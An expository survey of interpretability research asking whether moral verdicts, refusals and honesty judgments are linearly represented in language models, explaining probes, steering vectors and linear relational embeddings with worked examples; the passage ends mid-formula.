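# Do normative and evaluative judgments have linear relational structure in language models?

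## What a linear relation is, and what would count as one for judgments

In research on language models, a relation is a mapping from subjects to objects, such as France to Paris, Miles Davis to the trumpet, or *cat* to *cats*. A relation is linear in a given model if multiplying the model's internal vector for any subject by a fixed matrix, then adding a fixed vector, gives a result close to the model's internal vector for the matching object. The country-to-capital relation is roughly linear. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) tested 47 relations and found good linear approximations for about half.

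Judgments have the same outward form, in that a model maps a harmful request to a refusal, a true statement to an honest assertion, and an act to a moral verdict. If these mappings were linear too, a simple tool could detect a model's judgment before it appears in the text, and a simple intervention might correct it. Whether they are linear depends on the definition of "linear", and researchers have used several.

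### Hidden states and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It works in layers. At each token, after each layer, the model holds a vector, called the hidden state. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta that appears in many of these experiments, the vector has 4,096 entries. A survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update that each layer performs. In simplified notation it is

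h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP term (for multilayer perceptron) comes from a small network that works on each token separately. Since every layer adds to a running sum, a vector that an early layer writes can still be present at the end. After the last layer, a further matrix turns the hidden state of the final token into one score per vocabulary item, and a standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

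A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states, along which some property may vary. The dot product w·h measures how far a hidden state h lies along a direction w.

Researchers find directions in two main ways. One is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier, on hidden states with known labels. The probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are learned, and g converts the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, W has a single row w, and the probe checks whether w·h + b is above zero. The other is to take a difference of means, which requires no training. Researchers subtract the mean hidden state of examples that lack the property, μ₀, from the mean hidden state of examples that have it, μ₁, to get the direction v = μ₁ − μ₀.

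To steer a model with a direction v, a researcher replaces h with h + αv during a run, where the number α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. The researcher can also delete the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it, which leaves h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v.

Researchers mostly compare two directions using cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which ignores the lengths of the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Two directions drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine near zero is what unrelated vectors produce by default. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this weakened earlier claims that models keep independent concepts at right angles. Even a cosine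 of 0.3 is far more than chance would give if directions were spread evenly. Real hidden states are not spread evenly, however, so it is safer to compare against directions from unrelated material than against random directions.

### Three claims under one name

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that models represent concepts as directions. The strong version, which covers all the concepts a model uses, is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version covers only some concepts and is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts it covers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there are several related hypotheses rather than one. Three of them matter for relations and judgments.

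The weakest claim is that w·h rises with a property, so that a single direction separates, say, true statements from false ones. It involves no subject or object, and so no map from one to the other.

A stronger claim is that a relation is a fixed offset, o = s + b, where s is the vector for the subject and o the vector for the object. In a well-known example from word vectors, adding the difference between *woman* and *man* to *king* gives a vector near *queen*. But Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

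The most flexible claim is that a relation is an affine map, o = Ws + b, with a matrix W as well as a constant b. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) traces the matrix form to Paccanaro and Hinton, who introduced linear relational embeddings in 2001, and the additive form to work on word vectors in 2013. The term linear relational embedding (LRE) now also refers to the affine map that Hernandez and colleagues extract from a model. They measure its quality by faithfulness, which is how often the map gives the same top answer as the full model.

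An offset is an affine map in which W leaves its input unchanged. It works poorly when several subjects share an object, because if o = s + b holds exactly, two subjects with the same object must have the same vector. Comforting a child and greeting a host should both get the answer "acceptable", so the model would have to represent them identically and could not tell them apart in any other respect. A matrix can avoid this by removing the differences that do not affect the answer. Matching musicians to instruments also requires this, because many musicians play the trumpet, and Hernandez and colleagues did find that an offset alone captured their relations less well than the affine map.

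With judgments that have only two answers, the affine claim runs into the opposite trouble and becomes too easy to satisfy. Let u₊ and u₋ be the vectors with which the model scores the words "acceptable" and "unacceptable" at its output. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the affine map prefers "acceptable" when

(u₊ − u₋)·(Ws + b) > 0

and the left side is just w·s + c, with w = Wᵀ(u₊ − u₋) and c = (u₊ − u₋)·b. The whole matrix has shrunk to one direction and a threshold. A high faithfulness score on a two-way verdict is therefore no evidence of anything richer than a property that lies along a direction, and guessing already gets half the answers right when the two verdicts are equally common. For country to capital the same score would mean much more, since the map has to pick one city out of a great many.

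Kiho Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that several notions of linearity, including whether a probe can read a property and whether a steering vector can change it, coincide if one measures angles with a suitable inner product. Lee and colleagues object that the proof covers only the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. They propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the property and the set of examples. The choice of property can determine the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the colours would have reported that the board was not linearly represented. A test for "morally wrong" could mislead in the same way if the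 model classifies conduct by a similar standard that nobody has labelled.

### Three tests

Judgments need more than a good score on one set of examples, and three tests supply it.

The test of consistent direction checks whether the difference vectors from individual examples point in similar directions. One takes pairs that differ in the judgment and, as nearly as possible, in nothing else, subtracts the hidden states within each pair, and computes the cosines between the resulting difference vectors. Averaging these vectors is not enough, because an average can be computed even when they point in very different directions. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), the prompt offers a choice between ten dollars now and a hundred in a week. The experimenter appends the letter of the impatient answer in one run and of the patient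 answer in another, then subtracts the two hidden states at that letter.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. When the difference vectors pointed in more similar directions, adding their average to the hidden state moved the answers more strongly and more reliably. Across all behaviours, the answers to about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, from 3% for the best behaviour to 50% for the worst.

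Content independence requires that a direction found on one subject matter or wording also works on others. Without this test, we cannot tell whether a probe has learned the judgment or a simpler feature correlated with it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from grammar, in which a probe that seems to detect nouns may only detect particular words. Similarly, a probe for harmful requests could be detecting only words like "bomb" and "poison".

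Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors from the same questions under seven styles of prompt. The vectors for different styles had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. Two directions can thus differ considerably in angle and still have similar effects. A test of content independence therefore has to measure a direction's effect on new material, with the cosine as supporting evidence.

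The composition test is whether the direction for a complex case can be built from the directions of its parts. If an act is both cruel and dishonest, the shift it produces should be close to the sum of the shifts for cruelty and dishonesty. Negation should reverse a direction. A property can pass the other two tests and fail this one, because agreement among simple cases does not determine what happens when a sentence combines them.

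### A worked example in two dimensions

The arithmetic below uses two pairs of phrases that Liga, Yu and Magnini wrote to find out whether models judge morals and manners with the same components (*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, 2026). The hidden states are invented and have two entries instead of several thousand.

| Phrase | Hidden state | Score along (4, 3) |
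|---|---|---|
| Comforting a crying child | (5, 4) | 32 |
| Mocking a crying child | (1, 1) | 7 |
| Greeting the host | (6, 2) | 30 |
| Avoiding the host | (3, −2) | 6 |

The difference vector of the moral pair is (5, 4) − (1, 1) = (4, 3). That of the etiquette pair is (6, 2) − (3, −2) = (3, 4). Both have length 5, so their cosine is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96. Because the vectors are so similar, the direction from the moral pair also separates the etiquette pair, as the last column shows. If a researcher sets a threshold halfway between the moral pair's two scores, at 19.5, the polite phrase falls well above it and the rude one well below, although no example of manners was used to find the direction.

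If greeting the host moves to (0, 2) and everything else stays the same, the etiquette difference becomes (−3, 4), and the cosine is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. Both phrases about the host then score 6 along the moral direction. They are still as far apart in the model as before, but a direction learned from morals can't be used to tell them apart. A cosine close to −1 would be even stranger, because rudeness would then score higher than courtesy along the moral direction.

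A high cosine supports content independence, but it also counts against a specifically moral direction, because manners share the direction. The direction might even reflect warmth rather than judgment, since "comforting" and "greeting" are warmer words than "mocking" and "avoiding", and two pairs are not enough to separate warmth from approval.

The original four states also show how easy it is to find the wrong direction. The difference of means between the better and the worse phrases is (3.5, 3.5), a verdict direction, which separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct. Subtracting the average of the host phrases from the average of the child phrases gives (−1.5, 2.5), a topic direction, which separates text about a subject from text that is not about it. Its cosine with the verdict direction is 0.24, and it places both phrases about the child above both phrases about the host, whether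 or not the conduct is acceptable. An experimenter who contrasts moral sentences with neutral ones also obtains a topic direction and may mistake it for a verdict direction.

If the relations compose, a phrase that is both cruel and rude should differ from a counterpart that is neither by the sum of the cruelty and rudeness offsets, (4, 3) + (3, 4) = (7, 7). If the measured difference were only (4, 3), the rudeness would have added nothing to the cruelty.

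### Decodable and used

So far, this section has covered what an observer can read from the model's states. In the example, adding the verdict direction (3.5, 3.5) to the state for mocking a child gives (4.5, 4.5), which scores 31.5, almost level with comforting. This increase follows from arithmetic and would occur in any model. Whether the model then calls the mockery acceptable depends on how its later layers respond to that direction, if they respond at all.

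Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called this the disconnect between a probe and the model it examines. The probe is a separately trained classifier, and the model does not use it. Belinkov reviews experiments that removed properties such as parts of speech from the hidden states. High probe accuracy before the removal did not reliably predict a large drop in the model's performance afterwards. Barez and colleagues describe a probe's success as evidence that information is present, which may include information left over from earlier processing. They also recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels as a baseline and counting only the accuracy above it.

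Probe accuracy does not reliably predict whether changing a hidden state will change a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in hidden states from another image flipped the answer at positions where probes recovered little of the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from certain positions with high accuracy, but the same swap no longer changed the answer. The distinction also applies to language models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a readable signal of correctness into an intervention, including the probe's direction and the difference of means. The outputs changed each time, but the success rate on new questions did not consistently improve.

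Part of the explanation is geometric. The best direction for reading a property avoids noise, and noise has no bearing on which way the property lies. Suppose that in the two-dimensional example the states within each class have nine times as much variance along the first axis as along the second. The means still differ by (3.5, 3.5), but the best linear reader divides each component by its variance and so points along (1, 9), relying almost wholly on the less variable second axis. Its cosine with the difference of means is 0.78. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best directions for reading and steering also differ in practice. For truthfulness and for sentiment, they built a continuous range of directions from the difference of means to the best linear reader, and compared them in three models at an equal side effect on unrelated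 text. At the layer they had chosen in advance, the best reading direction was never the best steering direction. Steering worked best along directions nearer the difference of means, and this pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Interventions are therefore necessary, but they also have weaknesses. If adding a direction changes the output, the direction can influence the behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that steering can work through pathways that have little to do with the model's normal mechanism. Removing a direction tests whether the model needs it. If removal has no effect, the model may still have used the direction but had another copy of the information elsewhere. The evidence is most convincing when addition and removal both have the predicted effect and random directions of the same size do not.

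### From a property to an action

The relation between a country and its capital exists in the world, and the model's answer describes it. Refusing harmful requests, by contrast, links a property of the input to something the model does. Developers train that link into the model. A request for poison, for example, doesn't entail a refusal, and developers could train a different response without changing any fact about poison.

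There are therefore three things to look for inside the model: recognition that the request is harmful, preparation to refuse, and the relation between them. Barez and colleagues define a refusal direction as the mean hidden state on prompts that the model refuses, minus the mean on matched prompts that it complies with. If all the refused prompts are harmful and all the others are harmless, this direction mixes recognition of harm with preparation to refuse, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. Separating them requires harmful requests that the model complies with and harmless ones that it refuses.

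Two judgments can each have a clean direction even if the relation between them is not linear. Let p be the score for harmfulness and r the score for refusal. The relation is linear if r = ap + c for constants a and c, so each equal increase in p changes r by the same amount. But r could instead stay low until p passes some threshold and then rise sharply. Probes for both harmfulness and refusal would still succeed, and steering along the refusal direction would still work, even though the relation between the two scores is nonlinear.

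The relation between a true statement and an honest assertion has the same structure, since a model can represent a statement as false and produce it anyway. The relation between an act and its verdict is more like the one between a country and its capital, because the object is a word that the model supplies in answer to a question. But Hernandez and colleagues tested their maps only on facts that the model already recalled correctly. Verdicts can't be looked up the way capitals can, so a "correct" verdict can only mean one that agrees with some group of people.

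Linearity has to be tested for a specific model, layer, judgment and set of examples. Does a single direction or affine map reproduce the judgment? Does it still work when the subject and wording change? Do the directions for simple cases add up to those for complex ones? Would the model judge differently if the direction were removed?

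## How language models decode factual relations

When a language model completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", much of the computation happens at the name, before the word "plays". In the early and middle layers, the model adds facts about Davis to the hidden state at the last token of his name, including his instrument and facts irrelevant to the sentence, such as his birthplace. Researchers call this enrichment. Later layers then move the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

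Hernandez and colleagues studied this second step. It runs through many nonlinear layers and is very complicated for some relations, but for others a single affine map closely approximates it. Claims that judgments are "linear" use the word in the sense established by these experiments, so readers need to know how researchers find such a map and how much a good score proves.

### Extracting the map

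Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and o the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after the final layer. For a fixed prompt c, the layers in between define a function, o = F(s, c). This function is nonlinear, but near any one subject s₁ a first-order Taylor approximation describes it well:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₁, c) + J₁(s − s₁)

J₁ is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in each entry of o for a tiny change in each entry of s. In GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model used in most of these experiments, J₁ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The approximation has to work close to s₁, but the hypothesis is that the same matrix also works far from s₁, for every other musician.

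To test it, Hernandez and colleagues take eight subjects with their objects, compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at each, and average:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ]

The prompt for each of the eight examples includes the other seven to make clear which relation is meant. Because this method requires no training, it avoids the usual worry that a linear probe may learn the task by itself. It also reproduced the model's answers more often than a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples.

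The map needs one correction. W predicts the direction in which o changes from one subject to another, but it underestimates the size of the change. For four relations that Hernandez and colleagues measured, the true change was between 2.5 and 4.3 times the predicted one. They blame layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors inside the model and so discards their length. Their remedy is to multiply W by a constant β, which gives the final form of the linear relational embedding:

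LRE(s) = βWs + b

For GPT-J, β is 2.25 for all relations. Average faithfulness is 0.43 without the correction (β = 1) and 0.59 with it. At β = 0, the map gives the same output for every subject, but it still matches the model's output 17% of the time because in some relations many subjects share the same answer.

### Running the map forwards and backwards

Faithfulness tests the map in the forward direction, on new subjects. The test uses only facts that the model recalls correctly, which for GPT-J left 4,652 of 9,696 factual examples, and it scores only the first token of the answer.

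The second test, which Hernandez and colleagues call causality, runs the map backwards. Suppose the goal is to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. Cat Stevens plays the guitar, so his prompt supplies a suitable output state o′. If the map is right, the change in s that would turn o into o′ is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Strictly, the right side should also be divided by β, but they left out the division because larger edits worked better. They then replaced s with s + Δs, let the remaining layers run as usual, and counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the top prediction.

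A full inverse of W works badly because it amplifies noise in the directions that W transmits weakly. Suppose W doubles the first coordinate of a vector and shrinks the second to a hundredth of its size. For an output change of (2, 0.1), the inverse gives an input change of (1, 10). If the 0.1 was only noise, nearly all of the edit is noise. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert W only along the directions it transmits strongly, which in this example gives an edit of (1, 0).

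An edit might also succeed trivially, by writing the word "guitar" into the hidden state. To rule this out, they pasted the output vectors for the new answer directly into the subject's position, which worked less well than the computed edit. They also replaced Davis's state with Stevens's actual state, which gives the best result any such edit could be expected to achieve. Across layers, the computed edit's success rose and fell almost exactly with that of this direct replacement.

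### Results for 47 relations

Of the 47 relations, 26 are factual, 8 involve common sense, 6 involve grammar and spelling, and 7 reflect stereotypes. For the 48% of relations with good approximations, the map matched the model for most subjects. A bare offset did worse than the map in every group, and reading the answer directly from s, without a map, also did clearly worse. The map failed on the subject's initial embedding, before enrichment, so it depends on what the early layers add.

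Rewording the prompt made little difference to faithfulness. Four ways of asking for a capital gave scores between 0.84 and 0.87, and three ways of asking for an occupation gave 0.41 to 0.46. The choice of layer mattered much more. In GPT-J, the map from athletes to their sports worked at layers 7 to 17 and then collapsed. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the later layers drop facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. The collapse disappeared when they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the answer came directly after the name. A search at a single late layer could therefore miss a relation that is linear at earlier layers.

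The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average. Across relations, faithfulness and edit success had a correlation of 0.84, which is the main evidence that the maps describe something the model uses. This correlation is somewhat inflated, because Hernandez and colleagues chose β to make the two measures agree as closely as possible and chose the layer for each relation to make the edits succeed. With layers chosen for faithfulness instead, the correlation was still high, at 0.74.

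Linear decoding fails most clearly for the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers at any layer. The other relations that linear methods reproduce poorly also tend to have the names of people or companies as answers. A model can therefore recall facts correctly without decoding them linearly.

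Relations described as "approximately affine" can differ in how much they depend on the map's matrix and how much on its constant. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* tested the two separately. For 14 relations between word forms, such as singular to plural, the matrix alone reached 90% faithfulness and the full map 95%. For other relations, the matrix alone reached 40% and the full map 61%. In Llama-7B, the relation between things and their colours depended mostly on the constant. Adding the constant to the subject's state gave 45%, the matrix alone gave 19%, and both together gave 70%.

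A map can also recover a fact that the model is not about to state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time. The map, applied to the model's internal state at the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases. When they instead stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%.

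### One map for several relations

A map that captures the relation between cities and their countries should not work for dishes. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied every map to the subjects of every other relation. They scored the maps against the correct answers rather than the model's own, so "faithfulness" in their results means accuracy.

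With the original 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own subjects, but several scored above 0.7 on another relation's subjects. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. In this set, maps that return a country worked on one another's subjects, as did maps that return an opposite. Scores were zero between groups that shared no property. The three maps that link occupations, university degrees and character traits to a gender scored about 0.65 on their own and one another's subjects. The map built from occupations did better on character traits than the map built from character traits.

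Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are property extractors. For example, the hidden states for Rome and for pizza might both contain a component for Italy. A map that picks out the country component gives the right answer for both without needing to represent "is a city in" or "is a dish from".

Some of the overlaps have more mundane causes. The map from a word to its first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. In another block of relations, the answer is already part of the subject's name, as with theorems named after mathematicians, so the map only had to copy it. Human intuition about which relations belong together was unreliable. The gender relations split into two blocks, one for roles and one for people's names, and none of the relations about age grouped together.

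If many maps do the same thing, they should all fit in much less space. The 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a network with fewer than a million to generate all of them, and its maps were more accurate than the originals. This comparison favours the network, because it learned from the correct answers, whereas each original map came from eight examples. On subjects held out of training, the network did at least as well as always guessing the most common answer in only 34 of the 47 relations.

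They also had the network produce maps for relations left out of its training set. Except in arithmetic, it succeeded only where the training set contained a near-duplicate. After training on some relations of the form "number plus X" and "number minus X", the network produced maps for the others that were right 96% of the time. These relations have a regular order, with "plus 6" between "plus 5" and "plus 7", which most relations between words lack.

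A map that takes acts to "right" and "wrong" with high accuracy could be specific to morality, or it could extract a general property of being good or bad. Telling these apart requires testing the map on films and weather, where a general map would work equally well.

### Predicting linearity without the relation

Some relations are linear in language models and others are not. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that much of this difference can be predicted from the subjects alone.

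Their tool, the entity lens, reads out what a model associates with a subject before anyone asks a question about it. They place the subject in a neutral prompt, "X is known for", and compute Jacobians for eight reference subjects of the same type, such as eight other countries. For an entity with hidden state s, the lens is

lens(s) = mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the hidden states of the reference subjects. Applying the model's output layer to the result gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. For Russia, the high-ranking words should be those that the model associates with Russia and not with Spain or Italy, such as "vodka" and "Kremlin".

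Rohweder and colleagues then looked up where the model's own answer to a factual question stood in this ranking. The lens had no access to the question or to any list of answers. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they did this for 28 relations and compared the typical rank with the faithfulness of the ordinary affine map. The rank correlation was 0.74. Ten of the relations show the pattern and its exceptions (ranks are rounded):

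| Relation | Faithfulness of the affine map | Median rank of the answer under the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete to sport | 0.95 | 17 |
| City to country | 0.89 | 3 |
| Country to capital | 0.88 | 7 |
| Landmark to country | 0.80 | 49 |
| Person to occupation | 0.71 | 550 |
| Company to headquarters | 0.54 | 17,000 |
| Star to constellation | 0.47 | 3,200 |
| Country to currency | 0.40 | 31,000 |
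| Person to father | 0.07 | 5,100 |
| Company to chief executive | 0.05 | 32,000 |

They explain this by salience, meaning that a relation is linear to the extent that the model associates the answer with the subject even when it isn't asked for that answer. To check this without the lens, they let the model write freely about each subject. The correct country appeared in 96% of its texts about cities, and the correct mother appeared in 10% of its texts about people. Across 14 relations, answers that appeared more often in these texts also tended to appear more often in the lens's top five (correlation 0.57).

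The result did not depend on how common the answer words were or on any one type of subject. The correlation became slightly stronger after controlling for the number of subjects that share an answer, which separately affects faithfulness.

This result is less secure across models. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and it was lowest in GPT-J, the model used for most of the original results. In Qwen3 8B, applying the output layer directly to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the lens did (0.79 against 0.66), and different wordings of the neutral prompt gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73. Within a single relation, the lens poorly predicted which facts the affine map would get right (median correlation 0.24). The subject's representation therefore explains a good part of the difference between relations, but how much it explains depends on the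 model.

#### What the relation contributes

Rohweder and colleagues also tested which part of the affine map specifies the relation. They split the map into the part that depends on the subject, βWs, and the constant b, then combined the constant from one relation with the subject part from another. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Brazil, so that the two answers would differ.

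The intact capital map produced 12 of the 22 capitals, and it still produced 12 with the subject part from the largest-city map. The largest-city map's score fell from 12 to 8 with the subject part from the capital map. For 24 athletes, swapping the subject parts between "plays the position of" and "plays the sport of" changed the score from 19 to 21 for position and from 22 to 21 for sport. The capital map's constant produced none of the capitals by itself.

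In these cases, the constant mostly determines which question the map answers, while the matrix provides information about the subject that is useful for several questions. These maps can partly separate Canberra from Sydney, which a map that extracted only "a city of this country" could not do. This qualifies the conclusion of Christ and colleagues. The matrix is still partly specific to the question. With a subject part from the neutral prompt, the capital map named only 7 capitals and the largest-city map only 4 cities.

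#### Scores that mean less than they seem

Rohweder and colleagues also found faults in the standard scoring method, which checks only the first token. A map that predicts "University" gets credit for any university whose name begins with that word, and the model's scored answer was just "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation. Two relations between presidents and years initially scored 1.00 because OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space token before a number, and both the map and the model were predicting that space. Their corrected scores were 0.74 and 0.79. If the error had gone unnoticed, the headline correlation would have been 0.42.

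The model associated some names with a different subject from the one intended. The data list Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token under the lens was a fragment of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen works in that field.

Scoring only the first token can lead to the same mistakes with verdicts. It would count "not acceptable" and "not my place to say" as the same answer, because both begin with "not."

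### Why some answers are already in the subject's state

Salience does not explain why a model's state for France so readily contains Paris when its state for a company does not contain the chief executive. One possible explanation is that the model saw France and Paris together more often in training. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of 25 factual relations occurred together in the training data of three models. They compared these counts with the success of the backwards edits.

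The correlation was 0.82, higher than for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J, and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues also tested eight versions of the OLMo models saved during training. A relation that passed the threshold early had a good linear map early, so the amount of exposure seems to matter more than the stage of training.

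Linearity and knowledge mostly increased together, but not always. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits succeeded for only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. The gap was reversed for the relation between dishes and countries early in training, when edits succeeded 65% of the time but the model answered correctly only 42% of the time.

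These are correlations, since Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered data. The strength of the correlation also depends on what one measures. For OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.46 with the number of documents that mention both subject and object, but 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone.

It is also unclear how to apply the explanation to judgments. Merullo and colleagues left out relations that are not factual because counting how often a subject and object appear together makes little sense for them. One can search a text for "France" and "Paris", but thousands of stories in which somebody lies and everyone suffers for it may never use the word "wrong".

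#### Answers stored side by side

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, give a theory of how a state could come to hold its answers in a linear form. Suppose there are R relations, and let a₁ be the vector for a subject's answer under the first relation, a₂ under the second, and so on. The simplest arrangement puts all the answers one after another in the subject's vector:

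s = (a₁, a₂, …, a_R)

The map for relation r is then a matrix W_r with the identity in block r and zeros elsewhere, and W_r s = a_r exactly. Decoding is linear because s already contains a_r, so the model only has to select the right block.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can store any set of facts about N subjects in this way if its vectors have about R log N dimensions. Doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions. The alternative is to give each subject an arbitrary vector and store the facts in the network's weights. The number of weights then has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, and no linear map can get the answer from the subject's vector.

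They trained small models on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see which arrangement training produces. Models with trainable subject vectors memorized all the facts for up to 16 relations with 128 dimensions. Models with subject vectors frozen at random values needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. Linear maps recovered the answers to every relation almost perfectly from the trained subject vectors, but did no better than chance from the frozen ones.

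In the most telling experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced all the facts by writing new random answers into the subjects' vectors, leaving the rest of the trained network unchanged. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, so it had learned to select answers rather than memorize particular ones. When a model had too few dimensions, about 80% of its wrong answers were correct for a different relation of the same subject, like giving a person's birthplace when asked for their occupation.

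The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five of them and could often read the answer from the subject's state, most easily between half and four-fifths of the way through the network. On an independent set of facts from Wikipedia, the probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. These results show that the answers are readable, but selection has been shown experimentally only in the small models.

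The theory still offers a possible explanation for the uneven results in real models. The subject's state may hold common, salient facts together, while the model retrieves the rest through another mechanism. The failure with chief executives would fit this explanation, though none of the experiments described here identified that other mechanism.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, two models that assign exactly the same probabilities to every next token share every linear property of the kind the paper defines. An accident of training therefore can't give one of them such a property and not the other. Two real models never agree exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a relation that is linear in Llama will be linear in Qwen.

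### Facts as a standard for judgments

A linear map returns an output for any input, including a subject the model has no information about. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations, so the right response was to decline to answer. One model, for example, answered "United States" when asked which country the non-existent Tedoso Hall is in. The models made up answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

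When models gave wrong answers about real subjects, the answers were more often of the right kind if the relation was linear. For example, a model would name a real country, but the wrong one. A map that extracts coarse properties would produce this pattern, since it can find the region where countries lie without information about the particular subject. However, Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the models, and a model may also say "United States" simply because it is a common answer.

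The result matters for moral verdicts because many of the acts people ask about are new to the model. A linear map would give a verdict on all of them, but its confidence would not be evidence that the model had used the details of the case.

Any claim that moral verdicts are "as linear as facts" must therefore specify which facts, since in OLMo-3-7B the same method reproduces 88% of the model's answers about capitals but only 5% of those about chief executives. Moral verdicts also differ from these facts in form. "Is this act wrong?" is a question about a whole description, and there may be no single name where the model's representation collects the relevant information. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) uses a definition that suits such questions better. Under this definition, the test is whether a linear classifier, given only the model's state for a text, can reproduce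 the probabilities that the model would assign to the possible answers if the question followed. The text can be a name or a description of what somebody did.

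## Evaluative questions tested with the same linear maps

Few experiments have put evaluative questions into the relational format. The largest is in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, where Valer and colleagues apply their definition to questions such as "Is this sentence true?" and "Is this a fact or an opinion?" Hernandez and colleagues' dataset also contains a few small relations about sentiment and stereotypes. None of this work tests judgments about right and wrong.

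### Reading the answer before the question

Suppose a model receives only the sentence "The capital city of Laos is Vienna." Let h(s) be its hidden state at the last token of this sentence s, after some layer. In a separate run, the model receives the sentence together with a question q, and gives a probability to each allowed answer y, here "True" and "False". By the definition that Valer and colleagues use, the question is linear at that layer if each answer has a fixed vector w_y and a constant b_y such that, for every sentence,

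p(y | s, q) = exp(w_y·h(s) + b_y) / Σ exp(w_y′·h(s) + b_y′)

where the sum runs over the allowed answers, whose probabilities add up to 1. The right side is a linear probe followed by a softmax. Its target is the model's own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the probe and the model have the same top answer, which is close to what faithfulness measures.

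Valer and colleagues train the probe to minimize the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model gives the answers probabilities p(y) and the probe gives them p̂(y), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p̂(y))

averaged over the sentences. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the model gives "True" 90% and the probe gives it 60%, they agree on the top answer, but the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

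A model that gave the same probabilities for every sentence would satisfy the definition trivially, since the probe could set all its weights to zero and rely on the constants. To detect this, Valer and colleagues compute a collapse score:

collapse = 1 − H(average answer) + average H(answer)

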